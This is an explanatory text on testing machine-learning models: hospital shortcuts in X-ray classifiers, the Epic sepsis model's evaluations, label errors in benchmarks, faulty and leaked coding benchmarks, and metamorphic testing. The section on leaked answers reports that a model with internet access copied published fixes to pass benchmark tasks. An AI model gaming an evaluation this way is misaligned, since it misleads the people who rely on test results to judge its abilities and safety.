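A model can learn the wrong thing from correct examples when a pattern in the training data predicts the label but has nothing to do with the real task. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. If the test set contains the same pattern, testing won't reveal the problem. Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from chest X-rays, because each hospital leaves traces on its images that are unrelated to the patient's lungs.

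### How an X-ray gives away its hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their images counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a case.

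The researchers scored their networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure in this field. Pick one sick patient and one healthy patient at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the sick one the higher score, with a tie counted as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. One network learned from NIH and Mount Sinai images together, and its results on new images were as follows:

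| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score is much higher for the two hospitals together than for either one alone. Knowing where an image came from doesn't help to rank patients within a single hospital, but it helps a great deal in the combined test set, because in most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH.

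The size of this effect is easy to work out. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the images without pneumonia. Suppose a program ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a 1 and every NIH patient a 0. Its AUC is the average of the two shares:

AUC = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried this ranking on their test images, where the mix was slightly different, and it scored 0.861. Their real network scored lower than that within each hospital.

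The researchers trained another network of the same design solely to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

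This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. To test that, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who compared the two networks on the usual test set, drawn from the same hospitals as the training data, would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

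The developers followed the standard rule for a fair test by using different patients for training and testing. This didn't expose the problem, because the test images carried the same tokens and the same difference in pneumonia rates.

Performance was clearly worse at the new hospital in three of five comparisons. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as they did where they were trained, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could have missed a moderate drop. Using a model only at the hospital where it was trained does not guarantee protection, because departments within a hospital can differ too. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards had scanners from different manufacturers and different rates of pneumonia, and a network correctly identified which of the two each portable X-ray came from every time. The researchers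 noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

When COVID-19 arrived, many teams built detectors from images of infected patients in one collection and images of uninfected patients in another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind to see what they learned. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative examples came from the NIH's archive of 112,120 images.

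The detectors did well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, did badly on the first set of images. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved the results.

The team then edited individual images. When they swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, the detector's estimated odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the patient's shoulders towards the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the COVID-positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

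The detectors may also have picked up some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to turn negative images into positive ones, and it made the lungs cloudier as well as changing the markers. But they concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. The detectors were reconstructions of published systems, so the exact share may not apply to any one of those systems.

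Testing a model at another hospital, called external validation, can still miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. The team found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a detector that relies on it will pass. Zech and colleagues point to a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that has learned to spot the tube could do well on archived X-rays from every hospital but would miss patients who had not yet been treated.

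Few teams tested their models on external data. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images. They found 2,212, of which 61 passed their screening (62 in the version published in 2021), and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these used a public dataset that already contained the images the model had learned from. Several papers used children as the comparison group, which would let a model score well by telling children from adults.

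The reviewers judged published evidence, so a model could have been better than its paper indicated. They excluded 215 deep-learning papers, mainly because the papers did not properly explain how the model was built. Still, the hidden overlap between datasets shows how much provenance matters. The team that tested on its own training images could not have discovered the overlap from the images' format or labels.

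### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a good test score from the right hospital doesn't show which rule the model has learned. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 patients, of whom 30 have pneumonia. Only those 30 have a cloudy patch on the lung, and the staff used a portable scanner only for them. A model that flags cloudy patches and a model that flags portable scans would both be right about all 100 patients.

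At a second hospital, 10 of 100 patients have pneumonia, again with a cloudy patch. Staff use the portable scanner for 50 patients, including 5 of the sick ones. The first model is still right every time. The second misses 5 sick patients and flags 45 healthy ones, so it is right for only 50 of the 100. The first hospital's data gave the learning algorithm no basis for choosing between the two models.

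D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models whose expected error on data like the training data is close to the lowest possible. This does harm when those models behave differently on other data, because the procedure picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

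The researchers showed this by training the same network on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. The resulting models had nearly the same test scores but differed on tests of more specific behaviour. The researchers found this in medical imaging, health records, language and ordinary photographs. DeGrave's group had the same problem with its COVID-19 detectors. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the group examined hundreds of models partly because randomness in training can produce so many different ones.

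Other shortcuts come from the training data itself. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have drawn on information that was not in the photograph. The best possible model for those data therefore had to use the ink, and every training run would tend to learn the same shortcut. To remove it, developers would have to change the data. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a sound model with an equally good score may already exist, and developers need further tests to find it.

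Conventional software can have a similar problem. Two programmers working from an incomplete specification may write programs that agree on every listed case but differ on others. But a programmer can find the differences by reading the code, and rebuilding a program from the same code doesn't change its rules, whereas retraining a network can change its rules even if the data, code and test score stay the same.

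D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a stated requirement that the ordinary test does not cover. A tester can compare results for different groups of patients, try images from another scanner, or change one detail of an image and see whether the model's answer changes. Swapping the markers on the COVID-19 images was a test of the last kind. Someone has to think of each requirement first, so stress testing brings back part of the work of writing a specification.

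### The Epic sepsis model

Most of the X-ray models were research projects, but doctors and nurses relied on a model sold by Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use. The model was meant to warn them of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognize as it develops. Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

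Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's 2021 article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were right.

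Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases of sepsis. It could not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Epic added, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. But with alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of them.

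The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures has more than one cause. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis in a way that was not useful to doctors.

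The definition matters because the model could use a doctor's suspicion as a shortcut, much as the skin-cancer model used ink. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Another Michigan study, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, measured the effect. The model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, which is close to guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

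This version's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is distribution shift of the kind Zech and colleagues found.

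### When the patients change

A hospital's own patients also change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic model's alerts in a week shortly before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in a week shortly after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

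The study did not check whether the alerts were correct. Some of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But because hospitals had designed their response to the alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, even a correct alert could have led staff to respond in the wrong way. The nurses noticed the rise because it was sudden and gave them more work. A fall in alerts might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

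Slow drift is harder to see because it can add so few errors that a ward would have trouble noticing them without counting. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised 7 more false alarms than it would have in the period it was trained on.

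The same can happen within one institution over a shorter time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 on X-rays from the collection it was trained on to 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution. The two collections overlapped in time, so the difference in dates alone can't explain the drop.

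### Newer evaluations

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a more flexible kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at four US health systems, on 227,091 patient encounters recorded after the new version went live. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the company had not overstated its results.

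The four sites still differed a good deal. The table shows the alert score each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and how many of the flagged patients had sepsis.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
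| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more sepsis cases. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The study's results exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count.

The model's old problem of predicting sepsis that doctors already suspect has shrunk. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. But all four health systems had first retrained the model on their own patients, so the study can't show how well it would work at a hospital that installed it without retraining.

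Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the same version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it for almost six months in 2024 without showing anyone its scores. They found no drift in that time. At one threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In Michigan, a similar share of the original version's alerts had been correct, but they had caught only a third of the cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently and had different patients.

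They then judged the same scores by three official definitions of sepsis:

- By the definition the model had learned from, 5,832 of 198,494 encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC was 0.89.
- By the one that Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94.
- By the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85.

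The model and the patients were the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the test oracle, the definition used to judge whether a prediction was correct. A hospital that reads an AUC in a brochure needs to know which definition and which hospitals it was based on.

These studies suggest that the failures of 2021 were avoidable. Better labels and inputs helped, and local retraining probably did too, because it makes the training data more representative of each hospital's own patients. But retraining means that hospitals with the same product run different programs, and each program needs its own test. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that a good result at one outside hospital does not guarantee a good result at the next.

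### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Frequent retraining is difficult to regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change to a device normally needs another review. A company that retrained its model every few months would have to keep submitting it for review.

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes in its original application how it intends to change the model later. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA first finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version on August 18, 2025. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, noted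 that the final text added a section on version control, which matters once a model can exist in many retrained copies.

A plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For retraining, the company has to explain how it will collect new data and keep test data separate from training data, and what results the new model must achieve before release. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

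CrowdStrike's channel files could change the sensor's behaviour after Microsoft had certified it, which shows why it helps to agree on tests in advance. A change control plan also lets behaviour change after approval, but it specifies the tests that each change must pass. The level of protection depends on those tests. Each retraining can produce a different model with the same overall score, so a plan that requires only a minimum AUC could let through a model that relies on a new shortcut. Stress tests and separate results for different patient groups would make that less likely.

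*FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a second document, a 67-page draft published in January 2025 that covers the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring after sale. In it, the FDA asks companies to explain how they manage their data and deal with bias. Companies should also test the device on groups that represent its future patients and watch for drift after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026. Even final FDA guidance consists of recommendations, whereas the EU's AI Act legally requires representative data for high-risk systems.

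Both documents call for test data that are independent of the training data. The X-ray studies show that whether such a test exposes a model's flaws can depend on how "independent" is defined. In Zech and colleagues' study, testing on new patients from the same hospitals did not reveal the shortcut.

Monitoring is also difficult because a model in use can change the records the hospital checks it against. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small at their four sites. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the scores hidden, but a hospital can't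 do that if it wants its doctors to act on the model's warnings.

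## Wrong labels in test sets: when the test is also data

Dutta and colleagues got three different scores for one sepsis model by changing which official definition of sepsis they used, and each definition was defensible. Test sets also contain answers that are clearly wrong, and a model can score higher by repeating them, as happened with the bank clerk's labels.

### Label errors in ten popular test sets

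Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test sets for images, text and sound. One of these has 50 million drawings, so they could not check every label by hand. They had a model predict the label of each example without having learned from that example. They used the predictions to estimate how often each kind of mix-up occurs (people are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player") and flagged the examples whose labels looked most doubtful. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

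| Test set | Contents | Labels found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Photographs | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Drawings | 10.1% |

The average error rate over all ten test sets was 3.3%. This is a minimum, because the workers saw only examples that the model had flagged. When experts checked 1,000 ImageNet photographs it had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet close to 20%. Most of those problems were ambiguities, such as a photograph that shows two of the listed objects. A different label was clearly right for only 3.2%.

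Correcting the label errors in ImageNet hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models. But when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the mislabelled photographs, the ranking reversed. NASNet, a large network, was first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, because a model can't match both the wrong label and the right one, but the result also shows that the larger models had reproduced more of the labellers' mistakes.

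The researchers then randomly removed correctly labelled photographs to imitate a noisier test set. Once the mislabelled share rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but anyone using the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50. Many companies' own data are probably that noisy. The insurance worker interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues put the share of wrong decisions at 10% to 15%.

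### What random label errors do to a score

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is wrong with probability *p*. Suppose also that each test label is wrong with probability *q*, regardless of what the model does. The test records an error when the model is wrong and the label is right, or when the model is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, and the mistake counts as a success. So:

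measured error = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

With 3% of the labels wrong, the results are as follows:

| True error | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.94% |
| 0.1% | 3.09% |
| 0 | 3.00% |

The first model makes ten times as many mistakes as the second, but its measured error is only about 1.3 times as high. If two hospitals each tested one of these models on 1,000 of their own patients, perfect labels would lead them to expect 10 errors from the first model and 1 from the second. With 3% of the labels wrong, they would expect about 39 and 31 measured errors, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

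The formula can also be written as *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which rises with *p* as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Random label errors therefore shrink the measured differences between models, but on a large enough test the better model still scores higher. The worse model can come first on such a test only if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The bank clerk who marked every transfer above 7 thousand as fraud made errors of this kind, and so did the people who labelled ImageNet.

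A team that knew *q* exactly could calculate *p* from the measured error, but in practice it would have only an estimate of *q*. If the measured error is 3.09% and *q* is at least 2.5%, the true error could be anything from zero to about 0.6%.

### Wrong answers in exams for language models

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions or tasks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, contain errors. The model's developers also audited their own Arabic tests and removed 935 of the 15,675 questions in a version of MMLU written in Arabic dialects. Translated tests are especially prone to errors because a translation can change which answer is correct.

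Harder exams can contain more errors because fewer people are able to check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of these without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some questions were revised because they were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption, not because the answer was wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

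In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. In the three that drew on published exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the automatic grader gave it no credit, although the reference answer, √6*P*/18, is the same quantity.

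The other three benchmarks consist of original questions by experts. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on them changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The rise in the first row is the least convincing. The physicists audited only questions that the model had failed and dropped the faulty ones, so the score was almost certain to go up. They also could not find questions where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong reference answer. CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 and used the same grader before and after.

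### Coding tests that reject working programs

Coding benchmarks use conventional software tests as labels. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of these benchmarks, each task comes from a real bug report. The model receives the report and the code, and writes a change. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix.

Those programmers were checking one particular fix, but a different fix may work just as well. In one task, the tests use a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A model fails the tests if it repairs the bug but gives its function another name.

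According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid developers had screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to remove problems like this. OpenAI later audited 138 of these tasks that one of its models often failed, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The company stopped publishing its scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It audited SWE-Bench Pro in July, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation.

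Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89:

| Main fault | Tasks | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up decides the result whatever the solution | 247 | Too low |
| The tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Too low |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Too high |
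| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Too high |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The two audits differ partly in what they counted. Dan and colleagues repaired 228 of the 247 tasks in the first row and discarded the other 19. Many of those repairs only narrowed the set of tests that the grader runs, so the total of 480 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks had been giving wrong results. Faults that let wrong programs pass are harder to find, because nobody complains about an undeserved pass. An audit of another benchmark, *CodeAssay* (2026), found 59 sets of tests that were too weak to tell right programs from wrong ones. In seven tasks, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

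To repair SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks. Whenever one rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is the same remedy as having a second person label the bank's test transfers. The best model now solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, so faults in 1% of them could outnumber its real failures.

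AI auditors are much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI to check 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment. People have not confirmed most of these reports. On three benchmarks with known faults, only 41% to 58% of the auditor's findings clearly matched a known fault, although some of the others may be real faults that nobody had listed. Even if only half of the flagged safety and alignment tasks were faulty, that would be a serious problem, because companies such as OpenAI use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

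### Leaked answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the bug reports and their fixes are on the web, where AI developers gather training data. OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce the fix or details of the bug report for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

A leak can also hide a faulty test by letting a model pass it from memory. One hidden test requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling that the project had added this setting around that version. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had found that faults made at least 82 of its 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible, which should have limited scores earned without leaked answers to about 84%. By September 2026 the top score was 97%, according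 to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The score alone is not enough to tell whether newer models remembered the fixes, became better at guessing unstated requirements, or faced tasks that were less difficult than OpenAI thought.

It is hard to measure how much leaks raise scores in general. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the file that needed changing in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that the study gives no margin of error. The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified had also been selected for clarity, which could make the right file easier to find. The paper's own audit found that many benchmarks were open to leaks but confirmed fewer actual leaks.

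Dan and colleagues more directly measured a leak during the test itself. One model with internet access copied the published fix for 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the 351 successes had depended on copying.

A programmer can cheat in a similar way by writing code that only gives the expected outputs for the known tests. A colleague who reads the code would probably notice, but memorized answers are much harder to find in a model's billions of parameters.

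### How many tests a rare failure needs

Even with perfect labels and no leaks, a test can miss failures that are rare. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a team needs so many tests that a model with failure rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

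Showing that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100 cases takes about 300 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

Wrong labels make testing take much more work. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 900 of its 30,000 tests, and someone has to check each apparent failure. The tests must also resemble the cases the model will be used on. Thirty thousand X-rays from the hospitals where Zech and colleagues trained their networks would have shown little about how well those networks worked in Indiana. Alenezi treats the decision to release a model as a judgment from a finite sample, which can stop being valid as the world changes.

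The same arithmetic applies to conventional software if testers choose inputs at random. The British flight-planning system had handled more than 15 million plans before the one that shut it down. By this rule, that record justified 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 1 in 5 million, and the true rate may well have been that low. But testers of conventional software can also choose inputs deliberately. This system's design document mentioned duplicate waypoint names, so a few tests with well-chosen duplicates could have exposed the fault. A trained model often has no document or line of code that points to the dangerous input.

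### Testing without a right answer

Sometimes nobody can supply a correct label. A report, for example, can be summarized well in more ways than anyone could list. Conventional software has the same oracle problem. A weather simulation calculates something that nobody knows yet, and there is no agreed list of results that a search engine should return for a query. Compiler testers struggle to say exactly what the output for a large program should be. Patel and Hierons (2017) reviewed methods for testing such "non-testable" systems. Even where an oracle exists, it can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

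One solution is metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.234. If a program gives two clearly different numbers, at least one is wrong. For a self-driving car, a tester can add light rain to a photograph of a road and check that the steering angle stays nearly the same, without knowing the ideal angle. Researchers tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, this way by altering the readings from its laser sensor and comparing the results with those for the original readings. They found previously unknown bugs in how it detects objects.

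The method would have caught the bank's unnoticed switch from dollars to euros. A tester could send the same $10,500 transfer through the old and new versions of the payments system. The model would flag it with the old version but not with the new one. Because the two decisions should agree, the tester would know something was wrong without needing to know whether the transfer was fraudulent.

Metamorphic testing would not have caught the clerk's wrong label. A sensible rule for the fraud model is that raising the amount of a transfer should never remove a flag, but a threshold of 7 thousand satisfies that rule as well as the correct threshold of 10 thousand does. Because metamorphic tests look for inconsistency, they can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Someone also has to write the rules, and some hold only approximately. For example, heavy rain should change how a car drives.

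Testing subgroups separately can reveal failures that an average hides. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends such tests for language models in areas such as healthcare, where the quality of advice might differ between groups. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 belong to a minority. A model that is right for 99% of the majority and only 50% of the minority still scores 98% overall. Separate scores would expose the problem, but 200 tests are too few to rule out rarer failures. Even if the model passed them all, the 3/*p* rule would support only the claim that its failure rate for that group is below 1.5%. Comparing groups also won't reveal labels that are wrong in the same way for every group.

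### Neuron coverage and its problems

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage, which reveals little about a trained model. A neuron is a small unit in the network that calculates a number from its inputs. The tester chooses a threshold *t* and counts the neurons whose output exceeds it in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

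Neuron coverage depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage on the same test is 4/6 (67%) with a threshold of 0, but 1/6 (17%) with a threshold of 0.75. Full coverage can also be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost every neuron.

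Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether higher coverage makes tests better. They generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognized digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They altered images slightly to fool the network, and for some sets they also chose alterations to activate more neurons. They compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

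The defects in this experiment were all mistakes on deliberately altered images, so the results don't show whether neuron coverage helps to find shortcuts or other faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. They point out that research has also questioned the link between code coverage and finding bugs in conventional software. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more encouraging results. The methods that raised coverage were also searching for inputs that fool the network, and those results probably came from the search rather than the higher coverage.

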